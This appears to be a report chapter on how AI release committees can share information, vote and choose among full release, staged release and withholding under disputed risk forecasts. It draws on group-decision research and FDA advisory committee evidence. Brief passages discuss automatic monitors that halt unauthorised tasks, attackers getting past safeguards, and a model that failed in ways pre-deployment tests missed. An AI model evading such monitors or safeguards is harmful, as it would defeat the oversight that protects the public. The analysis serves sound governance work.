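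Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups with a hidden profile, where some of the information was split among members, were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. They also mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by about two standard deviations. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

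Mentioning a fact may not be enough to change people's minds, because they judge new information in light of the preference they arrived with. One pair of experiments suggests that almost half of groups would miss the best option even if their members shared every relevant fact.

These experiments may exaggerate the problem, since the researchers chose the shared facts to be misleading. But a release committee is in a somewhat similar position when everyone has read the developer's file and only the engineer has seen the confidential logs. Before anyone recommends an option, the chair could ask each member what they know that isn't in the file.

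### How discussion strengthens the majority

Discussion tends to push a group further in the direction its members already favoured, which psychologists call group polarisation. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, support for the better candidate, A, rose from 67% to 85% among students who had all the information. In one version with a hidden profile, where the information favouring A was split among the students, support for the inferior candidate, B, rose from 61% to 75%.

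Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review compared two explanations for why people's views shift during group discussion. They may hear new arguments, or they may learn what others think and want to fit in. The evidence supported both, but the average correlation was higher for new arguments (0.75) than for comparison with others (0.44).

Members can reasonably change their forecasts in response to new arguments. But if four members have all read the same reassuring summary, they shouldn't lower their forecasts just because they repeat it to one another. When forecasts become more extreme after a discussion, the chair can ask each member which new fact changed their forecast.

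### Real dissent, assigned dissent and premortems

Stasser and Titus tested whether a divided group searches harder for the truth by giving half of each group a reason to prefer B and the other half a reason to prefer C. These groups did no better at discovering A. All seven of the hidden-profile groups that chose A happened to include at least two people who had preferred it from the start.

In a larger experiment in 2006, with a more encouraging result, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile about four job applicants. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best applicant. Groups whose members began with different preferences did significantly better, even when nobody had started with the right answer, and better still when one member had.

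A committee whose members agree can assign someone to argue the other side. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may be smaller when the best option is harder to identify. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that groups with an advocacy procedure discussed more of both shared and unshared information.

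Sincere dissent, if the committee has any, is probably better than assigned dissent. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues found that people came up with more solutions, and more original ones, after hearing someone who really disagreed than after hearing someone play a part. A chair whose engineer believes the probability is 20% should ask her to present the case for that figure, rather than ask a colleague who believes it is 1%.

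In a premortem, members imagine that the model has already caused a disaster and write down how it happened. This lets someone describe a weakness without openly opposing the release. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people in 2010 to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other ways of criticising it. The study measured confidence, so it can't show whether premortems lead to better decisions. A premortem could also make a harmless model look dangerous, because it is easier to write a vivid story about a disaster than about nothing going wrong.

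### When a majority is wiser than its members

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be right more often than any of its members. Suppose five members vote on whether a model's safeguards are adequate, and each is independently right 70% of the time. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 84%

Adding more members of the same quality would bring the majority closer to certainty.

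The result depends on the members making their mistakes independently. If all five rely on one report that is right 70% of the time, they are right or wrong together, so the majority is also right 70% of the time. Three such members are enough to bring the committee down to 70%, because they form a majority whatever the other two think. The theorem also implies that a majority is less accurate than its members when each is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the five is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the question is misleading, the majority is right 32% of the time.

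Requiring more votes for release makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common. For five independent members who vote honestly and are each right 70% of the time, the figures are:

| Votes needed for release | Safe models released | Unsafe models released |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 53% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 0.2% |

A yes-or-no vote also discards how sure people are. The five hypothetical members, whose forecasts range from 0.1% to 20%, would vote three to two for full release over the alternatives. Using the median forecast also leads to full release, while using the mean leads to staged release.

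### Voting against your own evidence

The last row of the table assumes members vote honestly, but a unanimity rule gives them a reason not to. Suppose the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, and each member privately runs a test that is right 70% of the time. One member's test comes out "unsafe". Her vote matters only if the other four all vote "safe", because otherwise another member's vote blocks the release anyway.

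She can therefore assume that the other four voted "safe". If they voted honestly, their four results were good and only hers was bad, so the odds that the model is safe are (7/3)⁴ × (3/7) = (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. A member who would release at 93% should vote "safe" despite her own bad result.

If everyone reasons like this, five votes for "safe" no longer mean that five tests came out well. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) analyses the same problem for juries. It shows that requiring unanimity can lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

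Suppose the five members consider releasing an unsafe model and blocking a safe one equally bad. The same reasoning then implies that a member with an "unsafe" result votes "safe" 58% of the time in equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing how they vote. The committee releases 18% of unsafe models and blocks 49% of safe ones. Under simple majority rule, it would make each mistake only 16% of the time.

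Members of a more cautious committee have less reason to vote against their own results under a unanimity rule. If members wanted to be 90% sure before releasing, a member with an "unsafe" result would vote "safe" only about 5% of the time, and the committee would release 0.4% of unsafe models. If they wanted to be more than 93% sure, everyone would vote honestly. Members who fear thousands of deaths would probably set their standard at least that high, so this argument against unanimity is weaker for severe harm than for ordinary faults.

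People do vote this way in the laboratory. In the experiments reported in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people decided by majority or unanimity, with or without discussion. Under unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of a conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what the theory predicted.

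Discussion before the vote removes much of the problem. If the five members honestly announce their test results, they all have the same evidence. They will then vote the same way if they also agree on how sure they need to be. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* extends the jury models to include communication and mistrials, and finds that unanimity then looks much better.

Members who disagree about how much risk to accept have a reason to withhold or slant information. An engineer who wants to be 99% sure a model is safe may keep quiet about a reassuring result if she thinks her colleagues would release at 80%. Timothy Feddersen, interviewed in Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), suggested that a unanimity rule doesn't encourage discussion as well as some people had thought. A committee can reduce the temptation to withhold test results by collecting them in writing before members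 know which way the others lean.

### Why experts hide their disagreements

Members may also care about looking competent. Suppose that half of all experts always know the right answer and the other half guess. If two experts agree, an outsider should raise the chance that each is competent from 50% to 60%. If they disagree, it falls to 33%, because at least one of them must have been guessing. Both therefore look better if they settle their differences in private and announce a single view.

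Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, show that when members want to look well informed, committees present a united front. This desire also makes an unconventional decision more attractive, because a decision that people wouldn't have expected from what was already known suggests that the members all had strong evidence for it. At a company that nearly always releases its models, a committee might therefore look especially well informed if it withheld one.

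The same concerns can distort what members tell one another. Visser and Swank find that members manipulate information if their preferences differ considerably from the decisive voter's. The best voting rule therefore balances honest discussion against having a decisive voter who shares the public's interests.

Publishing everything members say may not solve the problem. Visser, Swank and Swank (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, argue that experts whose transcripts become public will hold an unrecorded meeting beforehand. Their case study of the committee that sets US interest rates offers suggestive evidence of this. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members of that committee became less willing to disagree aloud with the chairman's proposals once they knew the transcripts would be published.

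*Committees As Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2018) studies committees that, like a release committee, may never learn whether their decisions were right. Members can't judge one another by results, so they rely more on what each person contributes to the discussion. This gives members a reason to prepare well, but it can also make them reluctant to admit that they don't know something.

### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

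Three members may each be consistent and still produce an inconsistent set of votes. Suppose they agree to restrict a model if it is capable of serious harm and its safeguards are inadequate. They vote as follows:

| | Capable of serious harm? | Safeguards inadequate? | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
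| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee votes two to one that the model is capable of serious harm and, separately, two to one that its safeguards are inadequate. It also votes two to one against the restriction that follows from those findings. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A chair who can choose whether the committee votes on the findings or on the restriction itself can therefore determine the outcome.

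Voting on the reasons catches dangerous models more often than voting on the conclusion. Suppose each member is independently right about each question 70% of the time. If the model is both capable and badly protected, the three members will correctly restrict it 61% of the time by voting on the two reasons, and about 49% of the time by voting on the conclusion. Voting on the reasons also causes more false alarms. If only one of the two problems is real, it leads to an unnecessary restriction 17% of the time, against 11% for voting on the conclusion.

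A committee that fears missing a dangerous model more than it fears a false alarm should vote on each reason separately rather than on the conclusion, and should choose this method before anyone knows how the members will vote. The choice of method matters less when members give forecasts, because a member who is 51% sure that the safeguards are adequate then counts differently from one who is 99% sure. The chair still has to decide whether to combine the members' forecasts on each reason or their forecasts on the overall conclusion.

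### What happened when the FDA changed how its committees vote

The best evidence about voting in real expert committees comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs and medical devices. When a decision is difficult, the agency can ask a committee of outside experts for advice. The members usually meet for a day, question the company and FDA staff, discuss the evidence in public and vote.

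Members of the FDA's advisory committees used to vote aloud one at a time, explaining their reasons. Since August 2007 they have voted simultaneously and explained their votes afterwards. *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes two reasons the FDA gave for the change: early voters might influence later ones, and a comment made during the voting might change how later voters understood the question. The votes remained public, partly because people suspected some experts of favouring the drug industry. In 2005, for example, ten of the 32 members who voted on a group of painkillers turned out to have financial ties to drug companies.

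*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%. After adjusting for other differences between the meetings, the estimated fall was from 45% to 32%.

Less copying would explain some of this fall, but the discussions before the votes had changed too. Members covered a wider range of subjects, as measured by software that estimated how far apart in meaning the words in each transcript were. Speaking time became more equal, and the share of questions that members addressed to one another by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. The broader discussion accounted for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimity. Discussion probably broadened because members who can't hear their colleagues' votes before casting their own have to find out what those colleagues think during the discussion.

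The recommendations also seem to have improved:

| Later problem with a recommended and approved drug | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued over safety or effectiveness | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Given its first boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Given a stronger boxed warning | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

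The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they hadn't simply become stricter. Newer drugs have had less time to cause problems, and when the researchers adjusted for this, only the fall in first warnings was statistically significant. All the committees changed at once, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA tightened its conflict-of-interest rules at around the same time. The researchers also couldn't count good drugs that the committees had rejected, because few of those reach the market.

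Speaking order can still affect votes when members vote simultaneously. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory* examined divided votes on heart devices between 1997 and 2005. Members who spoke later because of where they sat were more likely to be in the minority, even at meetings with simultaneous votes. One possible reason is that early speakers influence the rest of the discussion. A chair can at least change the speaking order between questions.

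The wording of the question also matters. In April 2026 an FDA committee voted 6–3 against a breast cancer drug, camizestrant. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA official, said members became fixated on the lack of evidence that patients lived longer (McKenzie, *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*). The trial was too small to show this, and the FDA had asked about a different benefit. A release committee could similarly vote on whether a model is "safe" when executives had asked whether it is safe enough for 200 selected users.

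Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, proposed moving away from what he called "gladiator votes", which reduce a meeting to one yes-or-no question. Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* describes the difficulties that the lack of a vote caused at a meeting about opioids. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* argues for keeping votes because they convey the committee's collective advice, but recommends that the FDA define when committees should vote. Written forecasts would meet part of Califf's objection, because they preserve nuances of opinion and still commit each member to a definite position.

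### How often the FDA follows the advice

The FDA's committees only advise, but the agency usually does what they recommend. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that the agency's actions matched 262 of 298 votes on drugs between 2010 and 2021, or 88%. It eventually approved 97% of the new drugs that committees had supported and a third of those they had opposed.

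The median time to approval was 74 days after a vote in favour and 700 days after a vote against. New evidence may have emerged during the longer wait, but the FDA seldom asked the committee to review it. When a committee did vote on the same drug again, it switched from opposing approval to supporting it in six of eight cases. A release committee that recommends delay should therefore ask to see any new evidence before the company releases the model.

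Agreement between the FDA and its committees doesn't prove that the committees had much influence. Daval and colleagues point out that the members may have predicted what the FDA was already going to do, or the agency may have organised the committee to get the answer it wanted. About half of the voters are temporary members brought in for particular meetings. According to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, the temporary members' majority matched the FDA's action 87.5% of the time and the permanent members' majority 80.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

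BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites an analysis by the bank Jefferies, which found that the FDA went against three of its seven committee votes that year, compared with 16% between 2020 and 2024. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend. An agency that isn't required to consult its committees can also avoid unwelcome advice by not convening them. FDA officials decided in September 2025 to phase out meetings on individual drugs, and no drug committee met for nine months before April 2026.

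### Where the comparison with AI fails

An FDA committee usually has results from trials that compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. Nobody can run a similar trial of a model's effect on society. Drugs also harm patients one at a time, so doctors can notice a pattern and the agency can add a warning. A release committee worries about rare events that could do enormous damage the first time they happen. It also can't count withdrawals and warnings over 17 years to find out whether a new voting rule has helped.

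The FDA doesn't sell the drugs it reviews, and its advisers work elsewhere. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the advisers and the executives who decide have the same employer. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* warns that members of permanent committees inside an organisation may vote strategically to protect their influence or their relationships with colleagues. They may also risk more by disagreeing, which would make a good voting procedure more valuable to them.

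Publicity is another difference. The FDA faced heavy criticism when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisers had voted almost unanimously against it. OpenAI's executives could overrule the Safety Advisory Group without the public finding out. An AI company could not safely publish a full transcript that discusses weaknesses in its safeguards, but it could announce that it had overruled its advisers.

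The finding about simultaneous voting probably still applies to AI, because AI experts on a committee are also tempted to wait for their colleagues to commit themselves. Voting simultaneously also takes almost no effort, so a company could reasonably adopt it on weaker evidence than it would need for a veto.

### Advice, majorities and vetoes

The outcome for the five hypothetical members depends on the voting rule. Full release wins under a simple majority but fails if any release needs four votes. Staged release then passes, because everyone except the member at 20% thinks it better than withholding the model. If each member has a veto, the member at 20% blocks staged release too, and the company withholds the model. If the committee only advises, the executives can choose any of the three options.

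When any single member can veto a release, the decision depends on the highest risk forecast. This protects the public if the most worried member has noticed something that the others missed. But the highest of several imperfect estimates is more likely to be too high than too low, and increasingly so as the committee grows. Suppose a model is safe and each member independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it unsafe. Five members with vetoes would block it 41% of the time, and ten would block it 65% of the time.

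Requiring four votes out of five is a reasonable compromise for a model whose weights the company can't recall. It lets two worried members stop the release without giving that power to one member who may be mistaken. The majority then has a reason to find out what worries the two, or to offer conditions that one of them would accept.

A veto can also change who joins the committee. Suppose a cautious expert would notice 80% of serious problems and, as an adviser, persuade the chief executive to act on half of them, so that 40% were stopped. If the job came with a veto, the chief executive might appoint someone more accommodating who noticed only 30%. Even if that person used the veto every time they noticed a problem, they would stop fewer problems than the adviser. These figures are invented, but anyone proposing a veto has to compare the people who would hold the job with and without it.

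The objection is strongest when the chief executive appoints the person with the veto, much as OpenAI's leadership appoints its Safety Advisory Group. It would matter less if independent trustees appointed the person for a fixed term that executives could not cut short. The company would still have some influence, because it could decide which models and test results the person saw.

Appointments matter even when a committee only advises. In June 2026 the FDA announced the members of a panel that would consider easing restrictions on several peptides, a group of unapproved drugs popular with supporters of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary. Perrone (2026), in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, reported that some members promoted these drugs. In July the panel narrowly recommended broader use of four of them, although Fidler (2026),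 in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, describes a lack of substantive evidence that they work and are safe. This case doesn't show how a different panel would have voted, but one or two appointments can decide a close vote.

### What a dissenting member should write down

A member who loses the vote can still leave a record that helps the executives now and the committee later. "I have serious concerns about this release" does neither. The engineer could write something like this instead:

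> I put the chance of severe harm within a year of full release at 20%, mainly because I think skilled attackers have an 80% chance of getting past the safeguards. The majority thinks this is much less likely. A two-week test by outsiders would show which of us is right. If the testers can't get past the safeguards, my forecast falls to about zero and I would support full release. If they can, it rises to 25% and I would withhold the model.

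The dissenting member's note contains her forecast, her reasons, the main point of disagreement and the evidence that would change her mind. An executive who reads it can see that two weeks of testing might settle the matter. If the company releases the model without the test, the committee can still check later whether anyone got past the safeguards. If someone did, she was right about that part of her forecast, even if no severe harm followed.

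The members who voted for release should answer the same questions as the dissenter. Two of them may have supported it for incompatible reasons, and a record that covers only the dissent would hide this. The chair should also ask the majority to reply to the dissenter's main argument, so that readers can tell whether they considered it and why they rejected it.

Members should finish these notes before they learn what the executives have decided, and nobody should edit them afterwards. Once members know how a release turned out, their memory of how worried they were may shift to match the outcome.

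Some bodies already allow for disagreement. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) has an advisory panel from 30 countries and several international organisations. The report's procedures call for efforts to reach a consensus and for an explanation of where and why experts disagree, and they allow the report to note dissenting views. A release committee needs more detail than this, because its readers have to act on a particular model by a particular date.

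Deciding who should read the notes is harder. If the company publishes them with names, members may soften what they write or settle their differences before the meeting, as the research on reputation suggests. If only the chief executive sees them, they put little pressure on anyone. The company could give the signed notes to its board and outside assessors immediately, and publish the forecasts without names when it announces its decision. On a committee of five, colleagues will often guess who wrote 20%, so omitting names protects members more from public criticism than from their employer.

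## Choosing when the forecasts still differ

The five committee members have seen the same evidence, argued about it and written down their final forecasts, which still range from 0.1% to 20%. They can't avoid the choice by waiting until they agree, because the company would be withholding the model while they waited.

The members do agree on what the outcomes are worth, so each can calculate the value of every option from their own forecast, p. Full release is worth 1 − 40p, staged release 0.6 − 6p, and withholding 0.

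| Member's forecast | Full release | Staged release | Withholding | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0 | Full release |
| 0.5% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0 | Full release |
| 1% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0 | Full release |
| 5% | −1.00 | 0.30 | 0 | Staged release |
| 20% | −7.00 | −0.60 | 0 | Withholding |

Full and staged release are equally good when 1 − 40p = 0.6 − 6p, which gives p = 0.4 ÷ 34, or about 1.2%. Staged release and withholding are equally good at 10%. The committee therefore only has to decide whether to act as though p is below 1.2%, above 10% or in between.

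### Six ways to decide

The next table applies six rules to the same five forecasts. The third and fourth rows use the pooled figures the chair calculated earlier.

| Rule | Full release | Staged release | Withholding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most first-choice votes | 3 | 1 | 1 | Full release |
| Value at the median forecast (1%) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0 | Full release |
| Value at the logarithmic pool (1.4%) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0 | Staged release |
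| Value at the mean (5.3%) | −1.13 | 0.28 | 0 | Staged release |
| Lowest value over the range (maximin) | −7 | −0.6 | 0 | Withholding |
| Largest regret over the range (the smallest wins) | 7 | 0.6 | 0.96 | Staged release |

A plurality vote, which picks the option with the most first choices, gives each member equal weight and little reason to exaggerate. The most worried member would still have one vote if she raised her forecast to 60%. But the vote doesn't reflect how much each member thinks is at stake. The three who favour full release expect it to beat staged release by 0.37, 0.23 and 0.06, while the other two expect it to do worse by 1.3 and 6.4.

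The median has the same strength and nearly the same weakness. It is also close to the boundary here, so if the middle member's forecast rose from 1% to 1.2%, the result would change to staged release.

A committee can pool its members' forecasts and choose the option with the highest expected value, which takes account of how far apart the members are. The best argument for this rule is that, over many decisions, a committee with accurate probabilities will do better on average with it than with any other. However, the probabilities may not be accurate, and a disaster may be so bad that there are no later decisions to average it with. The member at 20% also contributes 4 of the mean's 5.3 percentage points, so a committee that uses the mean relies heavily on one person.

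### Preparing for the worst forecast

Some committees would rather not choose a single probability when they have so little basis for one. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) provides a rule they can use. The committee keeps every probability it considers credible, finds each option's lowest expected value across that set, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. With a range of 0.1% to 20%, withholding the model is worth 0 at every probability, while every other option has its lowest value at 20%. Those values are all below 0, so the committee withholds the model.

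This is less extreme than the older maximin rule, under which a committee judges each option only by its worst possible outcome, however unlikely. A committee using maximin would reject full release because of the possible −39, even if everyone put the chance of severe harm at one in a trillion.

The case for maxmin expected utility starts with a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability for the second urn can explain this, because red and black would each need less than a 50% chance. People who consider a range of probabilities and judge each bet by the worst one would bet this way, and their caution doesn't seem foolish.

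The main objection is that the most pessimistic forecast decides the outcome. On this committee, anyone who forecasts more than 10% can in effect veto the release. The committee could first drop forecasts that lack good support. If it dropped the 20% forecast, the highest remaining one would be 5% and the rule would favour staged release. But the outcome would then depend on which forecasts the committee counts as credible, and the rule provides no way to judge that.

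Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that people could weigh an option's best case along with its worst. For this committee, staged release scores highest if the worst case gets a weight between about 6% and 49%. Full release scores highest below that range, and withholding scores highest above it.

Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in the same year, measures how much worse each option does than the best one. If p is really 0.1%, full release is best at 0.96, so withholding has a regret of 0.96 and staged release a regret of 0.37. If p is really 20%, withholding is best at 0, so full release has a regret of 7 and staged release a regret of 0.6. The rule picks staged release because its largest regret, 0.6, is the smallest of the three.

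This rule counts lost benefits as well as harm, which suits a committee that worries about being wrong in either direction. It still depends on the most extreme forecasts. If the most worried member said 27%, staged release would have a regret of 1.02 and the committee would withhold the model.

Adding an option that the committee rejects can also change which option minimax regret selects. Suppose a member proposes withholding the model and using it in an emergency programme to repair the world's software, which would be worth 0.5 if p is 20% but −1 if p is 0.1%. The programme's largest regret is 1.96, so the committee rejects it. But it is the best option at 20%, which raises the largest regret of staged release to 1.1. The rule now selects withholding alone, whose largest regret is still 0.96. A chair who uses this rule should settle the list of options before anyone calculates regrets.

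None of these rules is right for every decision. In this example, staged release wins under the mean, the logarithmic pool and minimax regret. Full release wins under the plurality vote and, narrowly, the median, while withholding wins under maximin. Staged release is at most 0.6 worse than the best option at each of the five forecasts, which is a fairly good argument for it, provided that staging cuts the expected loss from 40p to 6p.

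### What "cannot rule out" commits a company to

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on the burden of proof, even if the members' forecasts stay the same. Suppose the company may fully release a model only if the committee can rule out a p above 1.2%. With forecasts as high as 20%, the committee can't, so the company holds back the full release. If the company may instead release the model unless someone shows that p is above 1.2%, the forecasts of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% are enough for the release to go ahead.

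AI companies have mostly used a cautious burden of proof when rating a model's abilities, as OpenAI did in its "cannot rule out" statement about Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion only the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. A committee that had to agree on the rating first might have taken weeks, during which staff would have kept using the model under the old controls.

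The rule guards against treating a dangerous model as harmless, but it makes treating a harmless model as dangerous more common, which also does harm. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it warned users that the extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, but the same precautions would have caused much the same delays and risk of disruption if the model had been harmless.

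Uncertainty about a risk can also last for months. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

"Cannot rule out" needs a probability threshold because no test reduces a probability to zero. Suppose a committee starts with a 30% chance that a model is at the Critical level, and a test gives a reassuring result for 90% of models below that level and 10% of models at that level. One reassuring result lowers the chance to 4.5%, a second independent one lowers it to 0.5%, and a third lowers it to 0.06%. A member who would rule something out at 5% needs one reassuring result, a member who would do so at 1% needs two, and a member who would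 do so at 0.1% needs three. Members who agree on every result could therefore still disagree about whether the company has ruled out the danger.

The committee can work out the threshold for imposing controls by comparing how bad the two mistakes would be. If missing a Critical model is 99 times as bad as imposing needless controls, the company should impose the controls whenever the chance that the model is Critical is above 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. People will disagree about how much worse the first mistake is, which is the right question to debate.

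OpenAI's rules don't contain such a figure. OpenAI does recognise in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, even though passing them doesn't show that it has. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the 2025 framework's sections on safeguards generally omit the level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". A company could answer this objection by committing, for example, to treat a model as Critical unless the members' mean probability is below 1%.

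### The value of waiting

The committee can now work out what a delay might be worth. Suppose the members treat their five forecasts as equally likely to be right, and a test could show which one is right. They would then fully release the model in three cases, stage the release in one and withhold the model in one. The average value of these choices is (0.96 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0) ÷ 5, or about 0.53. Without the test, their best option is staged release, which is worth 0.28. The test result is therefore worth about 0.25, or a quarter of the benefit of a harmless full release.

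No test is that good, but a cruder one would be nearly as useful. Suppose it could show only whether the correct forecast was one of the three low ones or one of the two high ones. After a low result, the average forecast is 0.53% and full release is worth 0.79. After a high result, the average is 12.5% and the committee withholds the model. Using the test and acting on its result is worth 0.6 × 0.79 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.47, so the test adds 0.19. If the committee knew that p was no more than 0.5%, it would gain nothing from learning whether p was 0.1% or 0.5%, because it would release the model either way.

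Nobody benefits from the model while the committee waits. If the benefits and risks accumulate evenly over the year, the committee could withhold the model for up to about five and a half months to find out which forecast is right and still do better than by starting a staged release immediately.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), showed that waiting has extra value when one of the options is permanent. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. Damming a valley is permanent, so a planner who leaves it alone keeps the choice of whether to build. A planner who compares only the average values of building and preserving ignores the value of keeping that choice, and will therefore build too often.

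A release committee cannot take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Suppose publishing the weights is equally likely to be worth 3 or −2, on a scale where continuing to host the model is worth 0. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.5. If waiting six months loses 0.2 but shows the committee which figure is right, it will publish only if the figure is 3. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 = 1.3, so the committee should wait even though publishing now is better on average than continuing to host the model.

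The argument for waiting depends on learning something during the six months. If no useful evidence arrives, waiting is worth only 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the committee should have published at once. Delay can also do permanent damage, for instance if attackers break into hospitals whose software the model would have helped repair. A member who asks for more time should therefore say what evidence is likely to arrive and which decision it could change.

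### Staged release and tripwires

Staged release lets a company learn while some people already benefit. Suppose the committee stages the model for six months, learns as much as it would from the cruder test, and then either moves to full release or withdraws the model. The six months of staged release are worth 0.14 and the six months after the better-informed choice are worth 0.24, for a total of 0.38. This compares with 0.28 for staging the model all year and 0.24 for withholding it for six months while running the test.

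*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave a limited number of its employees a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. A full release would have revealed the same failures, but to many more people and with more damage.

The size of the first group of users affects how much a company can learn. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, while OpenAI planned to offer its cyber tools to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed identity checks. If each user independently has a 0.1% chance of running into a particular fault in a month, there is a 4% chance that at least one of 40 users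 will find it, and an 86% chance with 2,000 users. But 2,000 users also have more opportunities to do harm, and someone has to check all their identities. A company could start with 40 users to look for common faults, then expand to 2,000 to look for rarer ones.

A tripwire is an observation, named in advance, that triggers restriction or a new review. For example, the committee could decide that if outsiders get past the safeguards twice in one week, access goes back to the first group until the committee has met. Naming the observation in advance makes it harder for the company to explain it away once restricting access would disappoint customers. For a good tripwire, the committee also names who is watching and how soon they must act.

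OpenAI's 2025 framework is looser. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will validate the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework sets no numerical threshold and doesn't commit OpenAI to restricting the model during the review. Firmer tripwires would fit well in the company's written list of conditions under which its reasons for a release would no longer hold.

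Some tripwires work automatically. On Astra, monitoring software can stop a task that looks unauthorised. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but tasks sent through other companies' software stop altogether. A sensitive tripwire like this will produce many false alarms. Suppose one task in 100,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 99% of those and wrongly stops one in 1,000 of the others. About 99 of every 100 tasks it stops will then be harmless. These false alarms may still be acceptable if a person can clear a harmless task in a minute, but a tripwire that shut down the whole model this often would be useless.

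Tripwires fail when harm takes too long to appear. A group that uses a model to plan a biological attack might need a year to carry it out, so six months without an incident would reveal very little. If the committee in the example learned nothing from six months of staging and moved to full release anyway, the plan would be worth 0.14 − 0.56, or −0.42, which is worse than withholding the model from the start. The committee should take reassurance from an untriggered tripwire only if a dangerous model would probably have set it off by then.

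They also fail when harm is hidden. Criminals don't report how they got past the safeguards, and a company can't monitor how people use weights they have downloaded. The trusted users in the first group are also a poor guide to how criminals will behave, though the company can partly make up for this by paying outside testers to act like attackers during the first stage.

Harm that nobody can undo is the hardest case. Under OpenAI's framework, the company closely tracks a type of severe harm only if people would feel it immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. A tripwire set off by such harm will always come too late, so the trigger has to be an earlier sign, such as a customer asking for help with one step of building a weapon, while the company can still cut off access.

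### Looking for options that do tolerably

Robert Lempert and two colleagues at RAND, a research institute, developed a different approach, called robust decision making, for problems where people can't agree on probabilities. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) recommends testing each plan against a very large number of possible futures. Analysts look for the futures in which a plan does badly, work out what these have in common, and change the plan to cope with them. The goal is a plan that does tolerably in most futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

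A water agency in southern California used it to examine its long-term plan for a changing climate. The plan did badly mainly when the region became much drier, less rain than expected reached the groundwater, and imported water ran short. The agency could look for ways to prepare for such a future without first agreeing on its probability.

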